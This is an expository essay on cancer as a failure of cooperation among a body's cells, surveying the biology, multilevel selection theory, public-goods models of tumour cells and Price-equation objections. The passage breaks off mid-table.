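# Cancer as defection by cells, and what the body's defences suggest for AI systems

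## What keeps the cells of a body working together

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells multiply beyond their normal limits and spread into tissue where they do not belong. Unlike the microbes in an infection, these cells carry almost the same DNA as the healthy cells around them. Many biologists therefore describe cancer as a breakdown of cooperation. In their view, a body works only because most of its cells multiply far less than they could, and cancer begins when some of them escape that restraint. Other biologists reject some or all of this description. The dispute is also relevant to AI, because several proposals for systems with many interacting parts use the body's defences against cancer as a model.

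### Somatic cells and the germline

A human being starts as one fertilised egg, which divides repeatedly to form tens of trillions of cells. A small group of these becomes the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. The rest, including skin, liver and brain cells, are somatic cells. A somatic cell may divide many times, but its line of descent normally ends when the body dies. Copies of its genes reach the next generation only through the germline. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) compares somatic cells to the sterile workers of an ant colony, whose genes are passed on by their fertile sisters.

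### The rules by which a normal cell divides

To divide, a cell grows, copies its DNA, prepares to split and then splits. At any given moment, most cells in an adult mammal are in quiescence, a resting state from which they can return to dividing. Liver cells, for example, start dividing again after a surgeon removes part of the liver. *Sleeping Beauty and the Microenvironment Enchantment* (Fiore, Ribeiro and Bruni-Cardoso, 2018) reviews how a cell's surroundings move it into and out of quiescence. In simplified form, a normal cell divides when all of the following conditions hold.

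- A growth signal reaches it. Yeast will divide wherever food, acidity and temperature suit it. An animal cell also needs growth factors, which are proteins that bind to receptors on its surface.
- It has a grip on its support. Most cells hold on to the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins and sugar chains, and without that grip they do not respond properly to growth factors.
- Its neighbours do not crowd it.
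- It has enough nutrients to build a second cell.
- Its DNA is intact. When DNA is damaged, a protein named p53 can halt division and start repairs, or trigger apoptosis, the cell's orderly self-destruction.

A cell that does not divide rests, matures into a specialised type that will not divide again, or dies. These growth rules are local because their inputs are molecules in the cell or touching it, and nothing in the cell represents the body as a whole.

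Several of the rules act on the same machinery. The retinoblastoma protein blocks E2F, a protein that switches on the genes for division. Growth factors activate enzymes that attach phosphate groups to the retinoblastoma protein, which frees E2F and lets the cell cycle proceed. Losing attachment to the matrix stops the cycle at this same step. Fiore and colleagues report that when experimenters blocked one common type of attachment protein, the enzymes became less active and the retinoblastoma protein stayed in the form that blocks E2F.

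Biologists differ on what a cell would do if left alone. Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation at Arizona State University, writes in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (2021) that cells can normally replicate only with "permission" from their neighbours. Fiore and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that cells may divide by default until their surroundings stop them. They cite experiments in which cells grown in a gel resembling the matrix beneath a gland formed small gland-like structures and then stopped dividing, although researchers kept replenishing the food and growth factors. This is good evidence that food and growth factors alone do not keep a cell dividing, but it does not show what a cell would do without any growth signals, since these cells always had them.

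### Contact inhibition

The rule about crowding is the easiest to observe. Normal cells scattered thinly over a culture dish divide until they form a continuous layer, then slow down and stop, which biologists call contact inhibition. A lack of nutrients does not explain it. *Cadherins and catenins in cancer* (2023), a review, describes an early experiment in which Whittenberger and Glaser added membranes from cells in full layers to sparse cells, which then divided less. At least part of the signal to stop must therefore be on the cell surface.

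Cadherins, surface proteins that link neighbouring cells, supply much of that cue. *The balance between cell cycle arrest and cell proliferation* (2014) models this process mathematically. As cell density rises, more cadherins engage and activate a chain of enzymes called the Hippo pathway. The pathway attaches phosphate to YAP, a protein that promotes growth when it is in the cell's nucleus. This keeps YAP outside the nucleus, and the cell no longer makes enough of a protein it needs to begin a new cycle. When cells in a dish are sparse, YAP returns to the nucleus and division resumes.

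Actual cell lines do not always fit the model. Restoring one cadherin to cancer cells that lacked it slowed their division, as expected. But *Same same but different* (2025), a review of contact inhibition, also cites a human colon cancer line in which cells lacking both that cadherin and p21, a protein that normally restrains division, stopped dividing and died.

A rule this local can still set the size of a whole population. *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition* (2026) models cells on a grid whose sites are either empty or full, with each cell responding only to its own neighbourhood. The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Suppose *n* cells are well mixed over *N* sites, and each divides at a rate *r* multiplied by the free share of its neighbourhood. That share averages about 1 − *n*/*N*, so the population grows at a rate of about

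*r* × *n* × (1 − *n*/*N*).

The number of cells grows almost exponentially while the grid is nearly empty and stops growing when the grid is full, although no cell contains any measure of that number.

Many tumour cell lines do not follow this rule. *Role of Yes-Associated Protein in Psoriasis and Skin Tumor Pathogenesis* (2022) describes their lack of contact inhibition and their ability to grow without support as notable traits. These traits break two of the five conditions above.

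### Mutations, clones and drivers

Cells begin to break the rules largely through mutation, a change in DNA that a cell passes to its daughter cells. Some mutations are copying errors, which no lifestyle can prevent. Others come from outside causes such as sunlight and tobacco smoke. The balance varies widely between cancers. Laplane and colleagues cite estimates that ultraviolet light drives more than 80% of the process in melanoma, a skin cancer, while internal causes drive more than 95% of it in gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Cells can also pass on changes to which genes are active, without any change in the DNA sequence.

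A clone is all the cells that descend from one cell and so carry its mutations. Older definitions also required the cells to be genetically identical, but descent alone is a safer criterion. Cancer cells mutate so fast that no two have the same genetic makeup, as ASU News' *Evolving the framework of cancer theory* (2024) explains in its account of a review by Lucie Laplane and Carlo Maley.

Most mutations make little difference to how well a cell survives and multiplies. A driver mutation helps the cells carrying it outgrow their neighbours, and drivers affect two main kinds of gene. One kind promotes growth, and biologists call such a gene an oncogene when a mutation makes it overactive. In lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, the mutations that help cells most include changes to *EGFR*, *KRAS* and *BRAF*. The normal *EGFR* gene codes for a growth-factor receptor, and the other two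 code for proteins that relay its signal inward. Mutant versions can send the signal without any growth factor, so the first condition on the list no longer restrains the cell.

Tumour suppressors are genes whose normal products restrain growth or remove damaged cells. They include *TP53*, the gene for p53, and the gene for the retinoblastoma protein. Cells carry two copies of most genes. One overactive copy of an oncogene can be enough to push a cell towards division, but a cell usually has to lose both working copies of a tumour suppressor before the restraint goes. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit only one working copy of *TP53*, so each of their cells has only one to lose, and they are extremely prone to cancer.

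The effect of a mutation depends on earlier changes in the cell. While *TP53* works, many further mutations trigger the cell's self-destruction. Once *TP53* is lost, the cell can survive them and accumulate more. Even a combination of driver mutations does not guarantee a tumour. Laplane and colleagues stress that the mutations must also arise in a susceptible type of cell and in tissue conditions that favour growth.

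### When a growth is a cancer

A neoplasm is a mass of cells with no useful function, usually one whose cells divide too much and disturb the order of the tissue. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines a neoplasm as a cancer if it invades through the basement membrane or metastasises. The basement membrane is a thin sheet of matrix that separates a lining, such as that of the gut, from the tissue beneath. A neoplasm metastasises when its cells settle at a distant site.

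A benign growth does neither. A polyp in the colon may contain millions of surplus cells and still be benign, because they remain on their own side of the membrane. A growth's size and speed do not determine whether it is benign. Benign growths can still do harm by pressing on what is next to them, and some later turn into cancers, as some colon polyps do.

The definition suits human medicine better than comparisons between species. In their survey of animals, plants, fungi and algae, Aktipis and colleagues use "cancer" for any growth whose cells multiply and specialise abnormally, whether or not it invades other tissue. Claims that cancer occurs across nearly all complex life usually depend on this wider definition.

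### Selection among cells

Darwin's theory applies to any population whose members vary, pass on their differences, and survive or reproduce unequally because of them. The cells of a body meet these conditions, so they evolve by mutation and selection during the body's lifetime. This process is called somatic evolution.

Early in the twentieth century the German biologist Theodor Boveri proposed that tumours arise from single cells with genetic faults. The evolutionary account of cancer took its modern form in the 1970s. In 1975 the molecular biologist John Cairns argued that any variant cell that multiplies faster should spread in tissues that renew themselves throughout life, such as the lining of the gut. A long-lived animal must therefore have some protection against natural selection among its own cells. Cairns found one in the layout of the tissue. The gut lining consists of many small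 pits, each with a few long-lasting stem cells that supply all its other cells. A mutant stem cell may take over its pit but cannot easily spread to the next one. The gut sheds the other cells, usually within days, along with any mutations they carry.

*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976) describes how a tumour develops when protection against cancer fails. One cell undergoes a change that gives it a growth advantage, and its descendants form a clone. These cells are genetically unstable, so they keep producing variants. Nearly all the variants die, because their metabolism is defective or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant outgrows both the normal cells and the rest of the tumour, and its descendants become the main population and produce new variants in turn.

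Each round of mutation and expansion makes the next more likely. Suppose a particular second mutation occurs once in ten million cell divisions. A lone mutant cell will almost never acquire it, but a clone of ten million cells will produce it about once each time the whole clone divides. *Somatic mutations in cancer development* (2011) describes an expanded clone as a larger target for the next mutation.

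Nowell had good evidence that most tumours descend from one cell. Some of this evidence came from women who had inherited two different versions of an enzyme, one on each X chromosome. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of its two X chromosomes, so these women's normal tissue was a mix of cells making one version and cells making the other. The cells within a tumour typically all made the same version. The evidence for stepwise selection was weaker. In one type of chronic leukaemia, patients usually had several mild years before a rapid final phase, when a new population of cells with extra chromosome changes often became dominant. Nowell conceded that such correlations do not prove that the genetic changes cause the progression.

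The model also explained why cancers are hard to cure. If variants keep appearing, some will resist whatever drug the doctor gives, and the treatment will select for them. Later work has kept the core of the model but added complications. Gloria Heppner showed that genetically different populations coexist in a tumour, whereas in the simplest version of the theory each new clone replaces the last. Laplane and Maley add that cancer cells sometimes fuse, and that their evolution can pause for a time or happen in bursts.

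### What remains in dispute

People who accept this biology can still disagree about what sort of event a cancer is. Aktipis and colleagues call it cheating, meaning that a cell breaks shared rules and gains a growth advantage. They do not imply intention, or even an evolved strategy. Critics can reply that the word fits badly when the cell's descendants die with the body.

Cancer cells can move through tissue, survive in strange surroundings and draw in new blood vessels. Selection would have had to do a great deal to build these abilities from scratch within one lifetime. Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, argues that they come mostly from wiring the healthy cells already had.

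In Nowell's model, cancer starts with a fault in a single cell. Fiore and colleagues hold that cells also divide uncontrollably when their surroundings no longer keep them at rest. Some biologists go further and say that cancer starts in the tissue.

Cairns's problem of protection also remains. Every person has trillions of cells, which make copying errors throughout life. Yet Laplane and colleagues quote figures showing that in the United States between 2017 and 2019, only 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men developed cancer before the age of 50. Something restrains almost all mutant cells for decades, and biologists disagree about how much each safeguard contributes.

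## The view that cancer is cheating among cells

The case for calling cancer cheating begins with why cells form bodies. The distant ancestors of every animal cell lived alone, and any of them could found a lineage with no fixed end, which most cells in a body cannot do. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss argued that selection among cells continued after they began living in groups, and that some features of animal development evolved because they curb it. Richard Michod later studied how such curbs could evolve. Athena Aktipis, Carlo Maley, Amy Boddy and Aurora Nedelcu have applied the same reasoning to cancer.

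On their account, selection acts at two levels at once, which biologists call multilevel selection. It favours the cells within a body that leave the most daughter cells, and the bodies whose cells keep to the common rules. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, adds that even a body of near-identical cells needs several overlapping checks on cheating. Those checks have to hold only until the animal is old enough to reproduce, so cancer in old age is unsurprising on this view.

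### Why cells cooperate

The standard explanation comes from W. D. Hamilton, who worked out in 1964 when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help another individual at its own expense. The condition is

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper in lost reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings *r* is one half, so help must be worth more than twice its cost. In a body that grew from one fertilised egg, *r* is 1 apart from new mutations, and the condition shrinks to *b* > *c*. A gene that makes damaged skin cells die will spread whenever the body's gain exceeds the cells' loss, because the body's eggs and sperm carry that gene too.

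Biologists call the return to one cell in each generation the single-cell bottleneck. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain that it also puts cheats at a disadvantage. If a mutation makes a cell contribute less to the body and that cell becomes an egg, every cell of the offspring carries the mutation. The mutants then have no cooperative neighbours to exploit, and their body does worse than bodies made of cooperators.

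The slime mould *Dictyostelium* shows what can happen without a bottleneck. Its amoebae live separately until food runs out, then gather into a single structure in which some cells form a sterile stalk and others become spores. In nature the gathered cells have an average relatedness of 0.98. That is high enough for a sterile stalk to evolve, but selfish traits, such as a tendency to end up among the spores, still spread. All complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell evolved in groups that grew by cell division rather than by gathering separate cells.

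A shared origin does not protect a body against new mutations. Hamilton's *r* applies to the gene in question, and a newly mutated gene exists only in one cell and its descendants. For that gene, the relatedness between the mutant and its neighbours is zero, even if the rest of their DNA is identical.

The second safeguard is a separate germline. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the germline is distinct after four rounds of division, and in humans after several weeks. When experimenters removed the germline cells from an eight-cell worm embryo, the worm developed normally, but its gonads contained no eggs or sperm because no other cell could take over the role. A mutant skin or gut cell in such an animal cannot pass its genes to the next generation however fast it multiplies, which removes most of the benefit of cheating. Buss thought an early germline evolved for this reason.

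### Animals that lack these safeguards

Humans, mice, fruit flies and *C. elegans*, which biologists know unusually well, have both safeguards, but Howe and colleagues point out that much of the animal kingdom is different. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, produces new individuals every few days as buds made of many cells. Many sea stars and flatworms split in two and regrow the missing half. Throughout life, sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep stem cells that can become either body cells or germ cells. Only a few groups, including vertebrates, molluscs and the large group that contains insects and roundworms, are known to have a strict, early germline. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of one planarian that reproduce only by splitting, and these worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives.

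Howe and colleagues found few documented cases of conflict among cells in these animals apart from cancer, though such conflict should be common if a body could not hold together without the two safeguards. In one case, colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse, after which some strains stop contributing to the shared body and persist only in its gonads and blood-borne stem cells. In another, certain mutations make men's sperm-producing stem cells divide faster, so the mutations turn up in more sperm than chance would predict and cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them.

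The scarcity of cases has two possible explanations. Other mechanisms may limit conflict, as they do in honey bee colonies, where the queen mates with many males and relatedness is fairly low, but workers remove the eggs that other workers lay. Or biologists may not have looked hard enough. Planarians from asexual populations carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than those from sexual ones, so selection could act on that variation, but researchers have not yet tracked its effects inside the worms. Either way, the evidence favours a modest version of the theory, in which the bottleneck and the germline reduce conflict but are not the only things that prevent it.

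### What the cells of a body share

In a 2015 review, Aktipis and colleagues listed five kinds of cooperation that any complex body needs, which they called the foundations of multicellularity. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) added a sixth, staying together. Each kind of cooperation has a matching cancer trait.

| Form of cooperation | In a healthy body | When it fails |
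|---|---|---|
| Restrained proliferation | Most cells stop dividing | Cells go on dividing |
| Controlled death | Surplus and damaged cells undergo apoptosis | Those cells survive and accumulate |
| Division of labour | Cells mature into specialised types | Cells stay immature or lose their specialised form |
| Resource sharing | Vessels distribute food and oxygen, and cells use them economically | The tumour draws in its own blood vessels and uses nutrients wastefully |
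| Upkeep of the shared environment | Cells maintain the matrix, and the body clears their waste | Enzymes and acid from the tumour break the matrix down |
| Staying together | Cells remain in their tissue of origin | Cells detach, invade and metastasise |

Aktipis and colleagues call the cheating in the first two rows demographic, because it changes the number of cells. They call failures of labour, resources and environment economic cheating, and suggest that a cancer may need some of both kinds.

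Aktipis and colleagues' list has had one modest success. Cancer biologists usually describe tumours by the "hallmarks of cancer", a set of common traits that Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg compiled from what tumours do. Aktipis and colleagues started from what a body needs, and noticed that the hallmarks left out lost differentiation, the failure of cells to mature into their proper type. Hanahan later proposed a hallmark that covers it. Pathologists had long graded tumours by how much specialised form their cells keep, so the theory revealed an omission from the hallmarks rather than an unknown fact. Maley and colleagues suggest a better test. They expect that fibroblasts, the cells that build much of the matrix, would multiply faster if they stopped using resources to build it. Cancers that arise from such cells should therefore often have stopped building it.

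The sixth foundation, staying together, was added because invasion did not fit well under the original five. In 2015 the group had classed invasion as damage to the environment, because invading cells often break through the basement membrane, but leaving a tissue is different from damaging it. Staying together also changes how a group can deal with cheats. In Aktipis's computer models, individuals who left a partner after being cheated did better than those who stayed and copied the partner's last move. A cell fixed in a tissue cannot leave a cheating neighbour, so the body has to detect and remove cheats where they are. Maley and colleagues think this need helped drive the evolution of immune systems.

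They also stress that these behaviours are older than bodies. Single-celled organisms slow their division in response to cues from others, die in an orderly way under some conditions, and build shared structures such as the slimy films bacteria form on wet surfaces. In bodies, cells came to do these things in response to signals from the group and for the group's benefit. A cell that breaks a rule can therefore harm itself. Normal cells stop dividing when food is short, which protects them from damage. Cancer cells often keep dividing, so fasting around the time of chemotherapy can leave them more exposed than normal cells to the drugs, which attack dividing cells.

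Aktipis and colleagues count a broken rule as cheating only if the cell gains an advantage, whether or not the behaviour evolved for that purpose. A slime mould strain that favours its own spores may have inherited the tendency from generations of successful cheats. A colon cell whose brake on division has failed through a copying error has no such history, but it counts as a cheat if its descendants spread because of the error. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, takes the social language further and describes cancer as the collapse of a "social contract" among cells, though as a way to organise known facts, not a formal model.

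### Cancer-like growths across life

If cancer is a breakdown of cooperation among cells, something like it should appear wherever complex bodies have evolved. Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature on seven lineages in which complex multicellular life arose independently: animals, two groups of fungi, land plants, green algae, red algae and brown algae. (Maley and colleagues now count at least ten such origins.)

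The growths vary widely. In the Philippines, 39% of the massive *Porites* corals had smooth tumours that destroy the coral's normal structure. Mutants of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* grow as a fast-spreading mass of unspecialised threads, which do not respond to growth inhibitors and tend to overrun neighbouring colonies. Mutants of one mushroom-forming fungus form mounds up to ten times the size of its normal fruiting body. Cacti grow broad, flattened crests that gardeners prize. Red and brown algae form calluses, masses of cells that have often lost much of their structure. In *Volvox*, a green alga with only two main cell types, mutations turn body cells into reproductive ones.

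Every form of multicellular life that had cancer-like growths showed lost or disordered differentiation and excess cells, although it was often impossible to tell whether the cells had divided too much or died too little. According to the review's summary, only animals and plants showed clear failures of resource sharing or upkeep of the environment. Metastasis seems to be confined to animals, apart from a few reports in plants. Rigid walls keep plant cells from travelling easily, whereas animals have a circulation that can carry cells.

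How much this supports the cheating view depends on how the reviewers identified cheating, which in most cases was by appearance. They took a lump as a sign that cells had broken the rules on division or death, and disorder as a sign that cells had broken the rules on labour. Few of the underlying studies measured whether the abnormal cells outgrew their neighbours, as the definition of cheating requires them to do. Bacteria, insects or fungi triggered many of the plant and algal growths, and in brown algae the role of mutation is unknown. A biologist who thinks cancer comes from disordered tissue rather than cheating cells could accept nearly every case on the list.

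The coverage is also uneven. Zoo records include more than 9,000 animal post-mortems, with cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds, but nothing comparable exists for seaweeds. Aktipis and colleagues found no reports of tumours in sponges or comb jellies, though they say that in sponges this may reflect a lack of study. The survey is good evidence that lost differentiation is as basic to cancer-like growth as excess division, but a different kind of evidence is needed to show that the cheating cell gains an advantage.

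### A growth factor as a public good

Game theory gives a reason why cells that stop contributing should spread. In a hypothetical example, cells live in groups of ten. Each "producer" makes a growth factor that adds 10 units of growth, shared equally among all ten cells, but making it reduces the producer's own growth by 2 units.

- If all ten cells produce, each receives 10 units and pays 2, for a net gain of 8.
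- If one cell stops, the group makes 90 units. The non-producer receives 9 and pays nothing, while the other nine cells are left with 9 − 2 = 7.
- If only five produce, the non-producers receive 5 and the producers are left with 3.

Non-producers do better than producers in every mixed group, so their share of the population rises. Eventually no cell makes the factor and each cell gains 0, although each would have gained 8 if all had produced it. A benefit that everyone can use, whether or not they helped produce it, is called a public good, and this outcome is called the tragedy of the commons.

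The example assumes that every extra dose of growth factor helps as much as the last. Real growth factors usually have an S-shaped effect, in which a trace does little, the next doses do a lot, and more adds almost nothing. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics in neuroendocrine pancreatic cancer*, model the benefit in a group of *n* cells with *j* producers as

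*V*(*j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*j*/*n* − *h*))),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here *h* sets where the curve is steepest and *s* sets how steep it is. One of their settings has groups of ten, *h* = 0.2, *s* = 30 and a cost of 0.2 for producing. The benefit to each cell is then as follows.

| Producers in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each cell | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

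A cell with no producers around it gains 0.05 by producing but gives up 0.2, so it loses. With one or two producers nearby, it gains about 0.45 and comes out ahead. With three, it again gains only 0.05. If cells fall into groups at random, averaging over all the possible groups gives two balance points, at about 5% and 31% producers. Producers die out if they start below the first point. If they start above it, their share moves to the second and stays there, because a cell does better by producing when the share is between the two points and worse when it is above 31%. Free riders spread in this version too, but they do not take over unless producers start below about 5%.

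Archetti and colleagues tested the model on mouse cells from insulinomas, which are tumours of the insulin-making cells of the pancreas. One cell line made the growth factor IGF-II, and the other lacked the gene for it. When grown alone without added IGF-II, the non-producers multiplied more slowly than the producers. With plenty of added IGF-II, they outgrew the producers, which indicates that making the factor slows a cell's growth. They also outgrew the producers in used culture fluid from producer cells, so they could use what the producers had released.

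The team then mixed the two lines and varied the amount of serum, a fluid rich in nutrients and growth factors. The results all matched the model's predictions. In 10% serum, the cells had little need for the IGF-II that producers made, and producers declined rapidly. In low serum, their share rose. At intermediate levels, the two lines coexisted, except that producers sometimes died out when they started rare. Mixed populations grew fastest when producers made up an intermediate share.

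The match is good, but the system was artificial. The non-producers came from mice in which researchers had deleted the IGF-II gene, and the cells grew in dishes. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (2019), which fits another model to the same data, notes that the experiments did not measure how many neighbouring cells share the factor. More importantly for the dispute over cancer, both lines were tumour cells. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that cells can free-ride on other cells inside a tumour, but it supports the claim that a tumour free-rides on the body only by showing that the proposed mechanism works in cancer cells.

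The result also implies that a drug that removes growth factor from a tumour may slow its growth at first, but producing the factor then benefits a cell more, so the share of producers rises. Archetti and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some patients relapse after such treatment.

### Tumour cells that cooperate

The IGF-II producers raise a difficulty for the cheating view. If cells become cancerous by ceasing to cooperate, it is odd that these cancer cells help others by producing IGF-II. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) collects many more examples of cooperation. In a mouse model of small-cell lung cancer, two types of tumour cell both spread to other organs when they grew together, but neither did alone. In a breast cancer model, one clone depends on a growth signal that another releases. Tumour cells that travel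 through the blood in clusters start new tumours more readily than single cells do.

Capp and colleagues consider several explanations. The simplest is by-product mutualism. A cell that releases a signal to attract blood vessels improves its own oxygen supply and its neighbours' too. It uses no extra resources to help them, so free riders have little to exploit. Kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, may also operate inside a tumour, since neighbouring cells often belong to the same clone. *Dynamic altruistic cooperation within breast tumors* (2023) points out that researchers have mostly described mutual exchange, and know far less about cells that produce a collective benefit but on balance reduce their own fitness.

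A more speculative idea is the "greenbeard" effect, named after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Capp and colleagues suggest CD44 as a candidate, a surface protein that helps breast cancer cells in the bloodstream stick to one another. Clustered cells survive better, while single tumour cells without CD44 die within about three days of detaching. Nobody has yet tested whether CD44 is a true greenbeard.

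Like Germain, Capp and colleagues think that tumour cells mostly reuse abilities inherited from healthy tissue, because a cancer lasts a few thousand cell generations at most. Many keep the most basic ability, sticking to their own daughter cells, even after escaping the controls of the surrounding tissue. A young tumour of this kind is a "cooperative cheater group" from the start.

*Cancer cell cooperation* (Sebens, Philipp and Adam, 2025) describes a 2025 study from Carlos Carmona-Fontaine's laboratory that found cooperation that free riders could not undermine. When the team starved cancer cells of the amino acid glutamine, only dense populations coped. The cells were releasing an enzyme, CNDP2, that breaks short protein fragments outside the cell into single amino acids, which any cell nearby can absorb. In a sparse population, too few cells contribute for this to work. Deleting the enzyme,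 or blocking it with the drug bestatin, stopped the cells from growing on the fragments and had significant anti-tumour effects in mice. Adding glutamine restored growth, so the drug had not simply poisoned the cells.

The team also grew normal tumour cells together with mutants that lacked CNDP2 and could only consume. The producers drove the mutants to extinction, both in long-term cultures and in living animals, although the simple public-goods game predicts that the mutants should win. Sebens and colleagues suggest that the cells' positions explain the result, since a dividing producer ends up surrounded by other producers and a dividing mutant by other mutants. AAU, an association of American universities, quotes the team as saying that competition is still critical to how tumours evolve, and that cooperation is important too.

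Archetti's model helps reconcile this result with the IGF-II experiment. In the model, producers can take over completely if the benefit of producing is large enough relative to the resources it uses, and benefits that stay close to the producer favour producing. Starvation raises the benefit, and growth in patches keeps it local. Conditions in serum-rich cultures are nearly the opposite.

In *Leveraging selection for function in tumor evolution*, Thomas, Capp and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal about whole tumours rather than single cells. They argue that a tumour persists or dies out depending on its group phenotypic composition, meaning the kinds of cell it contains and how they are arranged and affect one another. They call this selection for function. Suppose one type of cell divides slowly but attracts blood vessels. Competition among cells would tend to eliminate it,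 but small tumours without it starve, so the tumours that survive long enough for a doctor to find have kept it. This differs from ordinary group selection because tumours do not produce daughter tumours that inherit their composition.

Free riders could still undermine such an arrangement from within. Thomas and colleagues answer that a free rider also dies quickly without blood vessels or protection from the immune system, that tumour cells readily change roles, and that several clones often do the same job. These points are reasonable but do not fully explain how a costly role becomes common inside one tumour. The death of badly organised tumours explains only why the surviving ones look organised. Thomas and colleagues themselves say the idea needs more empirical support.

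A follow-up paper, *When effective anticancer therapies are, in fact, destabilizing the tumor's Group Phenotypic Composition* (Thomas, Dujon and colleagues, 2026), reinterprets existing treatments as ways of disrupting this organisation. One is adaptive therapy, in which doctors adjust the dose so that drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones. The paper acknowledges that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has designed a treatment explicitly to target the tumour's group composition, and that it is unclear why some disruptions end a tumour while others let it recover. The explanation was fitted to treatments already known to work, so the evidence for it is weak until it predicts which new ones will work.

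Defenders of the cheating view can reasonably reply to these findings that cheating is always relative to a particular group. A cell can break the rules of the body and still cooperate with other cells that have broken them. For example, the blood vessels that a tumour attracts help its cells at the body's expense. Aktipis and colleagues allowed for this in 2015, noting that advanced cancers can form many genetically different colonies and that multilevel selection can then favour cooperation within each colony. Maley and colleagues describe the return of cooperation among cancer cells as a major problem for treatment. The two camps overlap, since Nedelcu is an author of the paper by Maley and colleagues and of both papers on selection for function.

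This reply makes the view less simple. The unit that defects is often a clone, or several clones together, rather than a lone selfish cell. And if both selfish and cooperative tumour cells fit the theory, finding one or the other cannot confirm it. The theory must predict which will spread under given conditions, as the public-goods model did when Archetti and colleagues changed the serum.

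## The objection that cancer cells leave no descendants

When a cancer patient dies, the cells that won the competition inside the tumour die too, and none of their descendants founds another body. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, used this fact to argue that cancer is not a conflict between selection on cells and selection on bodies. Max Shpak and Jie Lu made a similar case in 2016. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, calls this the evolutionary dead end argument. According to his summary in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2021), these critics also deny that cancer cells are cheats, and think it misleading to compare the body's defences with the ways animal societies enforce cooperation.

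### How a cancer cell differs from a cheating bee

A honeybee worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If one of those males mates, his mother's genes, including any that inclined her to lay, enter another colony. Laplane and colleagues describe how nestmates attack workers that have developed ovaries. They also describe a Japanese ant, *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, that has no queens. Its workers normally reproduce when young and do the colony's work when older, but one lineage of large-bodied workers exploits the colony by laying eggs and doing little else, and their daughters inherit this behaviour.

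A colon cancer cell may leave billions of descendants, but they all die with the body, so the cell gains nothing over the timescale on which the ant lineage gains.

For the same reason, the body's defences are, on this view, closer to maintenance than to policing. Bees that eat a worker's egg take away her chance of a son, but when p53 makes a damaged skin cell destroy itself, the cell's line loses only a few years of existence. The cell's death also helps copies of almost all its genes, which the body's eggs or sperm carry.

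Defenders of the cheating view think cells can cheat even when their genes are nearly identical. *The real war on cancer* argues that there is an "inevitable conflict" between cell and individual because cooperation among relatives lasts only if something prevents cheating. Gardner tests mathematically whether that conflict exists in the evolutionary sense of the word.

### Selection as a covariance

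In the early 1970s the theorist George Price found a way to write selection as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Give each individual a genetic value *g* for some trait, and a relative fitness *v*, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Selection then changes the average of *g* by

change in average *g* = cov(*v*, *g*),

where the covariance is the average of *v* × *g* minus the product of the two averages.

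A made-up population of eight animals in two groups shows how this works.

| | Cheats | Offspring per cheat | Offspring per cooperator | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 of 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Group B | 3 of 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Let *g* be 1 for a cheat and 0 for a cooperator, and suppose that offspring resemble their parents. Half of the adults are cheats, and 24 of the 40 offspring, or 60%, are cheats, so the covariance is 0.10.

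Price also showed that the covariance splits into two parts that add up exactly:

cov(*v*, *g*) = covariance between the group averages + average covariance within the groups.

The overall average is 5 offspring, so the two groups have relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. Cheats make up 0.25 of the first group and 0.75 of the second. The between-group part is (1.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.05, because groups with more cheats do worse. The covariance within each group is +0.15, because cheats do better than their groupmates. The two effects sum to 0.10. People who describe cancer as multilevel selection mean this kind of tension, with cells as the individuals and bodies as the groups.

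### Weighting cells by their future

The example treats every animal's offspring as equally valuable, which is often wrong. Individuals can differ in their prospects for reasons other than their genes, such as age, sex or caste. Biologists then sort them into classes and give each class a reproductive value, the share it is expected to contribute to the gene pool of the distant future. They calculate this share as if all the genes in question were neutral, so that it measures the prospects of the class and not the merits of a gene. The formula becomes

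change in average *g* = sum over classes of *c* × (between-group covariance + average within-group covariance),

where *c* is the reproductive value of the class and each covariance compares only members of that class.

Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, applies the formula to two classes of cells, germline and somatic, and counts cancer cells as somatic. If somatic cells hold a share ε of the reproductive value, the germline holds 1 − ε, and the total has four terms. The last column gives invented values for a mutation that removes a brake on cell division.

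| Term | Weight | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germline, between bodies | 1 − ε | Germ cells in animals with and without the inherited mutation | −0.01 |
| Somatic, between bodies | ε | Somatic cells in bodies where the mutation is common or rare | 0 |
| Germline, within bodies | 1 − ε | Mutant and normal germ cells in the same body | 0 |
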